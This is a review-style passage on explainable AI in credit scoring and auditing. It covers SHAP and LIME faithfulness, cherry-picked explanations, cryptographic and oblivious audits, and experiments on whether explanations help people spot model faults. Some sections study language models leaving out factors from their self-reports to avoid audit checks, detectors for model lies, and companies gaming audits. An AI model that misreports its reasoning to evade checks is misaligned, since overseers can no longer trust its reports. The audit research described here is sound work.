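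The measured agreement holds only for applicants like those in the sample, and it can be easy to miss when it stops holding. Suppose a model refuses everyone below a certain income, and every applicant in the sample spends 30% of their income on rent. An explanation that attributes the refusals to low rent would match every decision. The bank then expands into cities with subsidised housing, where rent is unrelated to income. If half the applicants there fall below the income cut-off and half below the corresponding rent, agreement drops from 100% to 50%.

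The model hasn't changed, and the overall spreads of incomes and rents may not have either, so a bank that monitored each input separately might see nothing unusual. To catch the problem, it has to monitor how the inputs vary together or, more simply, keep comparing the explanation with the model on new files. The rent explanation was also wrong from the start about what the model used, and a test that changed only rent would have revealed this.

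### Faithfulness without an answer key

Seth and Sankarapu sort the many metrics for explanations into six families: faithfulness, robustness to small changes, whether the explanation highlights the relevant region, simplicity, sensitivity to randomised inputs or parameters, and mathematical properties. Good results on one family may mean little for another. For example, if a bank sent every applicant the same chart, the chart would score perfectly on robustness but could still misrepresent how the model made its decisions.

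Seth and Sankarapu attribute the underlying difficulty to a lack of ground truth, since no correct explanation exists to compare with. The Shapley rule's equal split of combined effects is a sensible convention, but no fact about the model makes it correct. Artificial data doesn't solve the problem, as the Bank of England staff experiment illustrates, because the known answer concerns the data rather than the model.

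Most faithfulness metrics therefore change the top-ranked inputs instead, which requires choosing replacement values. In the loan example, replacing the woman's income with values from all applicants raises her score from 30 to an average of 55, and replacing her debt raises it to 50. Income has the larger effect, which matches the original chart. With values from regional applicants, the average is 45 for income and 58 for debt, which matches the second chart. Each chart passes the test that uses its own reference group and fails the other.

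Some researchers avoid unnatural replacement values by removing the top-ranked inputs and retraining the model. But retraining produces a different model, which may rely more heavily on the remaining inputs. Seth and Sankarapu want future metrics to resist manipulation and to draw on human judgment. People can judge whether an explanation is useful, but Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using them to judge faithfulness still applies.

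A more promising approach is to ask questions whose answers can be checked by running the model. For example, anyone with access to the model can test whether another €5,000 of income would have lifted the score above the cut-off. To verify that income "contributed −17.5", they would first have to accept a reference group and a rule for dividing the points. Bilodeau and colleagues give essentially the same advice, which is to define the task first and then query the model.

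### The case for readable models

Rudin proposes using a model that needs no separate explanation. The theory partly supports her. An additive model sums one curve per input, so it has no combined effects to divide among the inputs. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of individual decisions for everyone only if it is already simple. If they are right, a bank that needs reliable explanations should limit its model's complexity before choosing a method to explain it.

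Günther and colleagues also prove that a SHAP chart is uninformative even for additive models, which have a readable form, if their curves can have any number of steps. The chart gives only one point on each curve, so the bank has to publish the curves themselves. A supervisor can then work out any applicant's score and see how a change would affect it.

The applicant also still has to choose a reference group. In the scorecard with 1 point for income and 2 for debt, income's share would change from −20 to zero if she compared herself with people who have the same income. With the scorecard, though, she can try several groups herself instead of relying on the bank's choice.

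Readable models can be as unstable as opaque ones. Lasso, a common method for producing short scorecards, tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and give the rest a weight of zero. One version of a scorecard might then base a low score on income and another on the debt ratio, and each explanation would be accurate for its own version. A reader who assumes the remaining input causes default makes the same mistake as one who reads too much into a SHAP chart.

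An additive model is also harder to read when it has many inputs. A model with 87 inputs has 87 curves, and any of the 3,741 pairs of inputs might need its own term. Rudin's case is limited to tables of meaningful inputs. A pixel or a fragment of a word means little by itself, so a sum of curves over pixels or tokens would be hard to read even if it predicted well.

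## Can an outsider verify an explanation supplied by the company?

A bank may have two accurate charts explaining why it refused the same applicant, one showing income as the main factor and the other showing debt. Either chart may confuse her, even if the bank is honest. If the bank expects her to sue, it has a reason to send the chart that is less useful to her lawyer, and she won't see the other one.

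### The argument from conflicting interests

The best-known case against relying on such charts comes from Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They combine law, philosophy and computer science to argue that post-hoc explanations of single decisions can't achieve what the law wants when the two sides have opposed interests. The argument has four premises:

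1. The company and the recipient want different things from the explanation.
2. Many explanations fit the same decision, and none of them is the one true reason.
3. The company chooses which explanation to give.
4. An outsider's test can show at most that the explanation is consistent with the model's decisions.

The people who give and receive an explanation sometimes have the same interests. Developers looking for a bug in their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, as do doctors and a company building a skin cancer tool together. But a bank knows that a refused applicant may use its explanation to contest the decision, so it benefits from giving one that she can't contest. Human experts have a reason to be truthful if they must explain themselves to the same people for years. A bank often lacks this reason, because a refused applicant gets a single explanation and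 never deals with the bank again.

Fines weaken this premise a little, since a bank that sends an authority a false chart risks a penalty. But if many explanations fit the decision, the bank rarely needs to send a false one. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to one person's result from a boosted-tree model of US incomes and got four different charts. SHAP attributed a large share of the result to age, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to capital gains. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant.

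The company chooses the model as well as the explanation method, its settings and often a reference group. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP charts could differ even for patients on whom they agreed. On the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression of similar accuracy. An examiner can object to an absurd setting but has no standard for choosing among several reasonable ones.

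The fourth premise concerns what the examiner can test. Suppose she may run any file through the model and see both the score and the explanation. She can check whether the inputs in the chart affect the score, but not whether the chart that ranks income first is more correct than the one that ranks debt first. With the source code and training data, she could also confirm that the bank ran a sensible method properly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this much access should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates for men and women in a sample of her own.

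### How far the argument goes

Even if the premises are true, an outsider can check more than the conclusion suggests. One query to the bank's model is enough to check whether a counterfactual is true of it, and a similar test would expose a letter that cites an input the model ignores. Consistency tests can therefore catch false explanations, but not selective ones.

The advice to ignore explanations also suits a supervisor better than an applicant. A woman can't learn from approval rates for 10,000 people why the bank refused her or what she could change. An examiner could compute an explanation for her, using a method and reference group that the bank did not choose. Like the bank's explanation, it would not be the only correct one, but nobody with an interest in the outcome would have selected it.

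Bordt and colleagues accept that a company always has some discretion over a black-box model. To remove that discretion, lawmakers would have to ban such models and require readable ones. The researchers expect readable models to be harder to misrepresent, but knew of no study that had tested this between parties with opposed interests.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has similar doubts. Its 2025 white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context*, is for specialists, including those on committees working out how to apply the AI Act. The BSI accepts that explanation methods help scientists make discoveries and companies improve their models, but it questions whether assessors and consumer protection bodies can use them securely and reliably. Yadav and colleagues note that researchers have produced misleading explanations in realistic settings.

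### Consistency checks and withheld alternatives

A consistency check compares explanations with decisions. Checking a single counterfactual takes one query, but checking a general statement takes many. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refuses everyone like her with debts above €20,000, and this is false for 1% of such people. An examiner would need to test about 300 random files from that group to have a 95% chance of finding an exception, because $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$, while the applicant has only her own file and letter. Yadav and colleagues reject consistency checks as a remedy for individual customers partly for this reason, and partly because the checks leave the customer to prove that the explanation is wrong.

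Applicants could pool their letters, but without access to the model they would rarely learn much. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) identifies one exception, when the company says it uses a simple type of model. A plain linear scorecard, for example, rewards higher income the same way for everybody. If one letter says a higher income would have secured a woman's loan, and another says a lower income would have secured a man's, the company can't have used that scorecard for both.

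Hinns and colleagues mainly study true explanations that a company selects to suit itself. In their example, a lender tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but not that it would also have approved it if she had been a man. They call such a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the lender's own criterion, such as changing as few inputs as possible. An auditor can prove cherry-picking by finding one better counterfactual, but to clear the lender, the auditor would have to show that none exists.

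In one test on US census data, an auditor had the model, the code and the lender's stated criterion. The first ten cases gave no sign of selection, but eight of the first 100 did. If 8% of cases reveal the selection, a random sample of ten misses it 43% of the time, and the auditor needs 36 cases for a 95% chance of detecting it.

General quality measures could not replace checks of individual cases. Hinns and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals with ones that avoided sensitive inputs, using 100 pairs of runs. In 25 pairs, the restricted counterfactuals changed fewer inputs on average, which would normally count as better. Random variation between runs was large enough to hide the selection of counterfactuals that avoided sensitive inputs. An auditor who reruns the lender's procedure and gets the same explanation still doesn't know what else the lender tried.

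They recommend limiting the choice in advance. Companies should declare their random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) and how much computation they use, and industries such as banking should agree on methods and selection criteria. The US commentary on refusal letters still leaves lenders much of this choice.

### What a cryptographic proof adds

ExpProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, has a bank publish a commitment that binds it to one model. The bank then proves to each applicant that it ran LIME correctly on that model. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

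ExpProof also prevents a bank from exploiting the randomness in LIME. LIME works from randomly altered copies of a file, so a bank could rerun it until it got an explanation it liked. Under ExpProof, the bank commits to a random number, and the applicant then supplies another. The sum of the two determines the altered copies, so neither side can control them.

Proofs about long calculations are usually slow, so the system checks LIME's answer instead of repeating the search for it. Suppose the explanation has weights $w$, and $P(w)$ measures how badly they fit, including the penalty for complexity. A standard technique gives a number $D$ that no set of weights can beat. If $P^*$ is the best possible value, then

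$$P(w) - P^* \le P(w) - D$$

When the right-hand side is close to zero, the weights are nearly the best available, and nobody has to retrace how the bank found them.

At the reported maximum of 1.5 minutes per proof, a bank with 10,000 refusals would need 250 hours of computing on a server with 64 processors. Checking all the proofs would take 20 minutes, and each proof is at most 13 kilobytes. Generating the proofs is practical for mortgages, but probably too slow for a shop that offers instant credit at the till.

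The proof still doesn't show that LIME is faithful to the model. When the applicant is far from the cut-off, for instance, the model refuses nearly all the altered copies of her file too, so LIME has few approvals to compare with the refusals. Yadav and colleagues therefore built a variant that searches for a file with the opposite outcome and runs LIME around that file. This gives LIME both outcomes to compare, but the explanation then describes how the model behaves near that file rather than near hers.

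The proof also does not show that the bank chose its model or its LIME settings fairly. The bank can publish the settings or commit to them in advance, but somebody still has to judge whether they are sensible. A regulator could prescribe the settings, which would make the proof more valuable.

### Audits that hide the test cases

A company that recognises a test can answer it differently from real applications. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements and removed the matching ads before the regulators could find them.

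A company can pass a small test by changing a few answers. Suppose a supervisor tests 400 applicants, half from each of two groups, and the approval rates differ by one percentage point more than she allows. The company has to change only two answers to pass.

The August 2026 paper proposes hiding the test with private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which one. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate files, and the company commits to a decision on each. The auditor then picks a random sample and sends encrypted requests. The company calculates its replies from the whole database, so it doesn't learn which entries she requested. She can read only those entries.

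She also includes some files for which she already knows the model's real decision. If the company changed its answer on one of these, she has caught it. With $k$ known files, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - qs)^k$$

where $s$ is the share of answers that the company changed, and $q$ is the probability that it fails to recognise a known file.

Godinot and colleagues calculated this probability for a company that tries to hide half of the difference between two groups. With 50 known files, hiding the test raised the probability from 20% to 36% for gender in credit card data, and from 68% to 90% for race in data on reoffending. On a hate speech dataset where the smallest group made up 8% of the files, the probability rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

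The gain depends partly on how cautious the company is. In these calculations, the company wants an 80% chance of passing but doesn't know which files count, so it removes the entire difference instead of half. A company that tolerated a higher risk of failing would change fewer answers and be harder to catch. The company still knows the full list of candidate files and could treat them differently from real applications.

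The protocol tests approval rates, not explanations. One could extend it by making the company commit to an explanation for every candidate file and then checking a hidden sample against the model. This would prevent the company from preparing careful explanations for the sample alone, but it could still choose the explanation that suited it best for every file.

### Checks that ignore the report

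A supervisor with little time might check only the inputs that a company lists as important, which gives the company a reason to list fewer. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this incentive for language models that report how much each part of a prompt influenced their answer.

To check a report, the verifier replaces or removes one part at a time, such as the requirement for punctuality in a question about hiring, and counts how often the answer changes. Suppose changing part $j$ changes the answer with probability $\Delta_j$, and the model reports $p_j$. The verifier tries $n$ changes and penalises the model by the squared difference between $p_j$ and the share that altered the answer. The expected penalty is

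$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

The first term is zero for a truthful report. The second comes from the small number of trials and applies even to a truthful report. If the true influence is 0.5 and the verifier makes three changes, the average penalty is 0.083 for a truthful report and 0.333 for a report of zero. But if the verifier checks only the parts that the model labels important, a report of zero receives no penalty because nobody checks it.

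Zhang and colleagues simulated an agent that always chooses the report with the lowest expected penalty. When the chance of a check rose with the reported importance, the agent reported 63% of factors truthfully and left out the rest. When the checks didn't depend on the report, it reported every factor truthfully. When only 10% of the checks didn't depend on the report, about 98% of its reports were still truthful. Giving the agent a bonus for each factor it listed led it to exaggerate factors that had no influence.

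The share of checks needed depends on how noisy they are. If all factors have the same influence $\Delta$, the formulas imply that telling the truth beats reporting nothing when the reserved share is larger than

$$\frac{1-\Delta}{1+(n-1)\Delta}$$

For an influence of 0.5, that is 25% with three changes per factor and about 9% with ten, so the 10% figure applies to the researchers' test questions and is not a general rule. Their proof compares a truthful explanation only with one that omits everything, although the simulations also covered partial omissions.

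Five commercial language models nearly always picked the report with the best payoff when the researchers spelled out the payoffs. When the models had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule, they chose a different report much more often. The experiments give little reason to think current models leave out factors on purpose to avoid checks. Companies are more likely to do this, although the study didn't test any. A supervisor who checks the reasons in a refusal letter would be wise to also check a few inputs the letter doesn't mention.

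### What each level of access reveals

A company can also favour itself through its choice of model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes companies that alter a finished model from companies that train many reasonable models and keep the one whose results they like. The paper studies decisions and estimates, but a company could in the same way choose a model because it likes the model's explanations.

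Selection is hard to detect because developers normally train many models and keep one. In a US home-equity dataset, 12.8% of applicants would have received the opposite decision from at least one other model whose error was at most 1% higher than the reference model's. In a small German credit dataset, the figure was 48.5%. Requiring the models to match on several measures of performance and fairness reduced these figures to 9.3% and 35.0%.

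The table applies the levels of access that Chou and colleagues describe to explanations. Each row includes the access in the rows above it.

| The auditor receives | What she can detect | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and explanations | Contradictions, including explanations that the stated type of model could not produce | Most alterations and selective choices |
| Answers to her own queries | False counterfactuals, and differences in how the model treats groups | An altered model, or answers prepared for the test |
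| Training data and code | An altered model, because the code produces a different one | Models and explanations that the company tried and dropped |
| A search plan filed in advance | A model or explanation from outside the plan | A poor plan, or an unfaithful explanation method |

The table assumes that companies describe their work vaguely or selectively but don't forge records, because forgery carries severe penalties.

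Queries are only useful if the company answers them honestly, and an auditor may not be able to tell whether it has. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who sometimes returned the model's answer to a different file. They scored methods for detecting these substitutions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal activity added about 0.11 more.

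Access mattered much less for estimating how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. With a reasonably large detector, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The model's outputs already contain this information, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

In a third simulation, the detector had to recognise lies by language models. With access to one internal layer and 100 examples, it scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 examples and no internal access. But detectors with full access that scored 0.99 on the type of lie in their training examples averaged only 0.67 on new types. A good score on a familiar type of lie is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch a new type.

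None of these simulations involved explanations, so they are only a rough guide to auditing explanations. An auditor who wants to know how often a bank's counterfactuals fail probably has more use for a large number of queries than for the model's weights. If she suspects that the bank gives her different answers than it gives its customers, more queries won't help. She would have to look inside the model or hold the bank to a commitment like the one in ExpProof.

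### Filing the search plan in advance

Chou and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which a company files its plan for finding a model before it starts the search. An auditor with the code and data could then check whether the final model came from that search. The reasoning is sound, but they didn't test how well pre-registration works in an audit. The plan would have to specify random seeds and selection criteria. Pre-registration would also prove little if the company had run the search privately before filing.

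A review of 54 laws, guidelines and standards and 11 court rulings covered ten settings, including credit scoring, hiring, insurance and court evidence. Every setting had some documentation requirement, and in most, an authority or court could ask for tests, data or code. No regulator in the review requires pre-registration, which appeared only where researchers chose it for their own studies.

Filing a plan in advance best suits a single analysis, such as an expert's model for a court case. US drug trials are a precedent, since researchers must register their statistical analysis beforehand. A bank that retrains its credit model every few months would have to keep filing new plans, and its aims might change in between. For such models, Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions, so that an applicant can contest a refusal using the version that produced it. Earnest, the student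 lender, already has to keep such records under its settlement with Massachusetts.

A bank could register its explanation procedure more easily than its whole search for a model. The entry would name the method, its settings, the reference group and the rule for choosing reasons. This would prevent the bank from picking a chart after seeing who had applied. But unless the regulator sets the reference group, the bank could still register the one that usually suits it.

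### Trade secrets and cost

Companies resist giving access mainly to protect trade secrets and personal data. They have some reason to worry. According to research cited by Goyal and colleagues, outsiders have used ordinary query access to copy models and extract training data. But this doesn't justify refusing every check, because some checks reveal little. A supervisor who tests one applicant's counterfactual learns only one decision. ExpProof doesn't reveal the weights, and private information retrieval shows the auditor only the entries in her sample.

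Code and training data are more sensitive. An authority or court can read them in confidence. European judges may already do so when a company cites trade secrets to resist a GDPR request. Evaluators who work inside AI laboratories also accept limits on what they can publish.

The work required for thorough checks is harder to avoid. Bordt and colleagues warn that re-examining or retraining a system built by a large team may be very difficult, if not impossible, even when the company discloses everything. No supervisor will do that over a €10-a-month phone contract. Some of the remedies shift work to the company, which has to compute the proofs or label the candidate files, but the supervisor still needs staff who can interpret the results.

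A supervisor could limit the work involved in routine checks by prescribing the explanation method, requiring a commitment to the model, and testing a hidden random sample of letters. The test would have to include some inputs that the letters omit. If all 300 letters in a sample passed, she could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the bank's letters would fail the same test. She could reserve code reviews and retraining for banks whose samples had problems.

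## Do explanations help people find faults in a model?

Even if the supervisor knows that a chart came from the bank's live model, and chose the method and reference group herself, she still has to notice any fault in the model. Experiments on explanations often measure other things, such as whether people trust the model more or make better decisions with its help.

Trust, decisions and fault-finding can move in different directions. Suppose a model recommends the right decision on a share $a$ of loan files. If a loan officer accepts a share $r$ of the right recommendations and overrules a share $c$ of the wrong ones, then

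$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)\,c$$

If a model is right on 90 files out of 100, an officer who accepts 80% of its right recommendations and overrules half of its wrong ones gets 77 decisions right. Suppose seeing explanations makes her trust the model more, so that she accepts 95% of the right recommendations but overrules only 30% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 88.5%, although she catches three errors instead of five. Even if she caught all ten, she might not learn what caused them.

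### Clinicians and biased models

The best-known test with professionals is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases they also saw a model's estimates, some of which came from deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model's estimates.

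Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Estimates only | Estimates and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the models were biased, heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have had no effect, and even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the harm caused by the biased models. The FDA's exemption for software whose reasons clinicians can review relies on clinicians catching faults more reliably than they did here.

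Heat maps add little when a model's predictions are already good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* summarises an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), which would move an average participant to about the 54th percentile. The gain was 0.05 and not significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation made no clear difference.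 Haag measured the accuracy of decisions, so the result doesn't show how often people found faults in the model.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

A validator often has to look for a problem without knowing what it is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in this situation, using image classifiers they had trained to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a text tag or a striped pattern.

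In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some got a warning that the model might rely on irrelevant cues. Participants saw the model's predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced it. The table shows the median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

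| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only concept scores led people to reject the faulty model, and only when people had been warned. The ratings are slightly more favorable to explanations than the paper's conclusion is, because heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty model's rating below the sound one's. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a validator who gave a credit model that rating might well approve it. The training images made people equally doubtful about both models.

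The researchers also compared the explanations by computer. On hand X-rays, heat maps showed a model's reliance on a hospital tag when the X-ray contained the tag. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so a validator could reject a sound model. Heat maps were much less reliable when the cue was a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues advise users who suspect that a model relies on a particular visible cue to examine inputs that contain it. A validator can therefore use an explanation to confirm a suspicion, but has to get the suspicion from somewhere else.

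*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a measure of how much information an explanation carries about such a cue. This puts an upper limit on what a person could notice from the explanation, but doesn't show that people actually notice it.

People with technical training have used explanations to find a planted fault. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, and a second look at the same pictures might also have helped,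 but the change is large. The fault may have been relatively easy to find, because snow is easy to see and the students already had two mistakes to examine.

### Errors in a credit model

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports the largest of these experiments, in which 8,860 UK adults judged five decisions by a simple credit algorithm. Two decisions were right. The other three were refusals, one based on false data, one on a single input, and one on a rule that left out a £280,000 income.

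The comparison group saw all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how it compared with past applicants' data, but not how the algorithm used it. A second group saw which inputs the algorithm used and how much each mattered. A third also saw sources and averages for those inputs, and a fourth saw all of this and the exact rule. The first column of figures shows the comparison group's result, and the other columns show the difference from it in percentage points.

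| | Data available | Inputs used | Inputs used, with context | The same, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged reliance on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Explaining the algorithm's logic made people more confident and worse at finding flaws in that logic. The sample was large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the big differences. Belton and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it made sense.

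Every group received an explanation, so the results only compare kinds of explanation. The researchers also took the "right" answers from their own simplified model of missed payments. In the case about reliance on one input, the applicant had a recent debt collection account, so a cautious lender could defend the refusal. Still, the comparison should worry a supervisor who has received a complete and accurate description of a bank's model, because the fourth group had something similar.

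### People's view of an unfair model

People do react when an explanation reveals discrimination. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and helped to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. There were 2,512 participants, according to Recruiting News Network's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation.

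In Chan's experiment, participants whose bonuses depended on borrowers repaying their loans wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, since they avoided the explanations less when he framed them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics. Bank staff who are paid for low default rates might therefore not open the explanations they are given, even faithful ones.

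Lower trust in a model can be a sign that an explanation has helped people see its faults. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) reports that the better people understood charts of biased models, the less they trusted them. A company that judges explanations of a biased model by whether they raise customers' trust would therefore pick the wrong chart. In a small study of hate speech detection, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that with some explanation methods, people's ratings of bias matched a measure of the model's actual unfairness fairly well. One of these methods removes words and records the effect.

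In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide invented parole cases. Each person decided some alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity with the charts than without any AI, and marginally fairer than with recommendations alone. The researchers generated the charts with random numbers, so there was no real unfairness to find. The experiment tests whether a bias warning changes how people behave, but it can't show that explanations expose biased models.

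### Language models' written explanations

Language models can argue for their answers in fluent prose. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether this helps people judge answers to problems they can't solve themselves. Secondary school graduates judged a model's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, half of which the model had got wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25 and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

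| Participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided arguments is an improvement, but each figure rests on about 100 responses, so chance alone could easily produce a gap that large. Participants called one-sided arguments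 helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind of explanation, but they also accepted wrong answers most often when they saw these arguments.

The results were much better on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared showing people a language model's answer alone with showing them its explanation too. Explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, correction of wrong answers from 27.5% to 47.5%, and overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. With these figures, the formula at the start of this section gives an AI accuracy of 60%, so people who saw explanations did better than the AI, and people who saw only its answers did worse.

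Explanations have helped professionals too, though perhaps not by helping them catch errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw its standard answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). The paper attributes the gain to radiologists judging the advice better. Yet when the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed them 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the standard answer.

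GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. The advantage held after one statistical adjustment for this, but it wasn't significant on the cases where all formats were equally right or equally wrong. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses was the worst format for preventing errors. When its first entry and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists chose that entry 80% of the time. Listing alternatives evidently doesn't have the same effect as arguing against the answer.

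Readers also find it hard to notice what an explanation leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on written reasoning with planted errors and found that missing steps were the hardest to detect. People's trust mostly tracked whether they agreed with the answer. An applicant refused by a bank would likewise find it hard to notice if the refusal letter gave accurate reasons but left others out.

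A model's written argument can help a reader check an answer to an LSAT question even if the model reached the answer some other way, because the reader can still find a bad step and reject the answer. But this only shows a fault in that answer. To find out that the model favours men, for example, the reader needs an explanation that reflects what the model used, and written reasoning often leaves that out.

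### When explanations help

Explanations most clearly helped when people could compare them with information they already had. LSAT questions contain all the facts needed to answer them, an applicant knows whether anyone has opened a debt collection account against her, and anybody can see snow in a photograph. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research: explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking an output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Deciding whether a credit model should have considered income is harder, because it requires a judgement about credit risk that the explanation doesn't supply.

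A second difference is whether the experiment included any faults. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit for clinicians, but all the advice in the study was correct. This is a fair test of whether explanations help people accept good advice, but explanations that merely persuaded the clinicians would have produced the same benefit.

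The materials that accompany an explanation may matter as much as its format. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. This is a correlation, and sceptical people may look at evidence more. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) found that teaching users where a model tends to fail helped them anticipate its errors, but did not find that it made their joint decisions with the model more accurate.

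A supervisor would therefore get more from a SHAP chart if the bank also sent the applicant's original documents, a list of the cues it had tested for and a list of the groups on which the model does badly, because she could then check the chart against them.

### Auditors, validators and regulators

Very few experiments seem to have tested whether model explanations help auditors, bank validators or regulators find faults. The closest ones examined other questions. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, studied whether more specific explanations change how carefully financial auditors think and how much they rely on advice when they use specialists for complex estimates. Two experiments described by Gies College of Business (2026) also involved auditors and AI-supported advice, but the researchers varied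 whether auditors first wrote about their strongest or weakest professional skill. The 71 "auditors" in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) were students, most of whom had never tested an AI system for faults.

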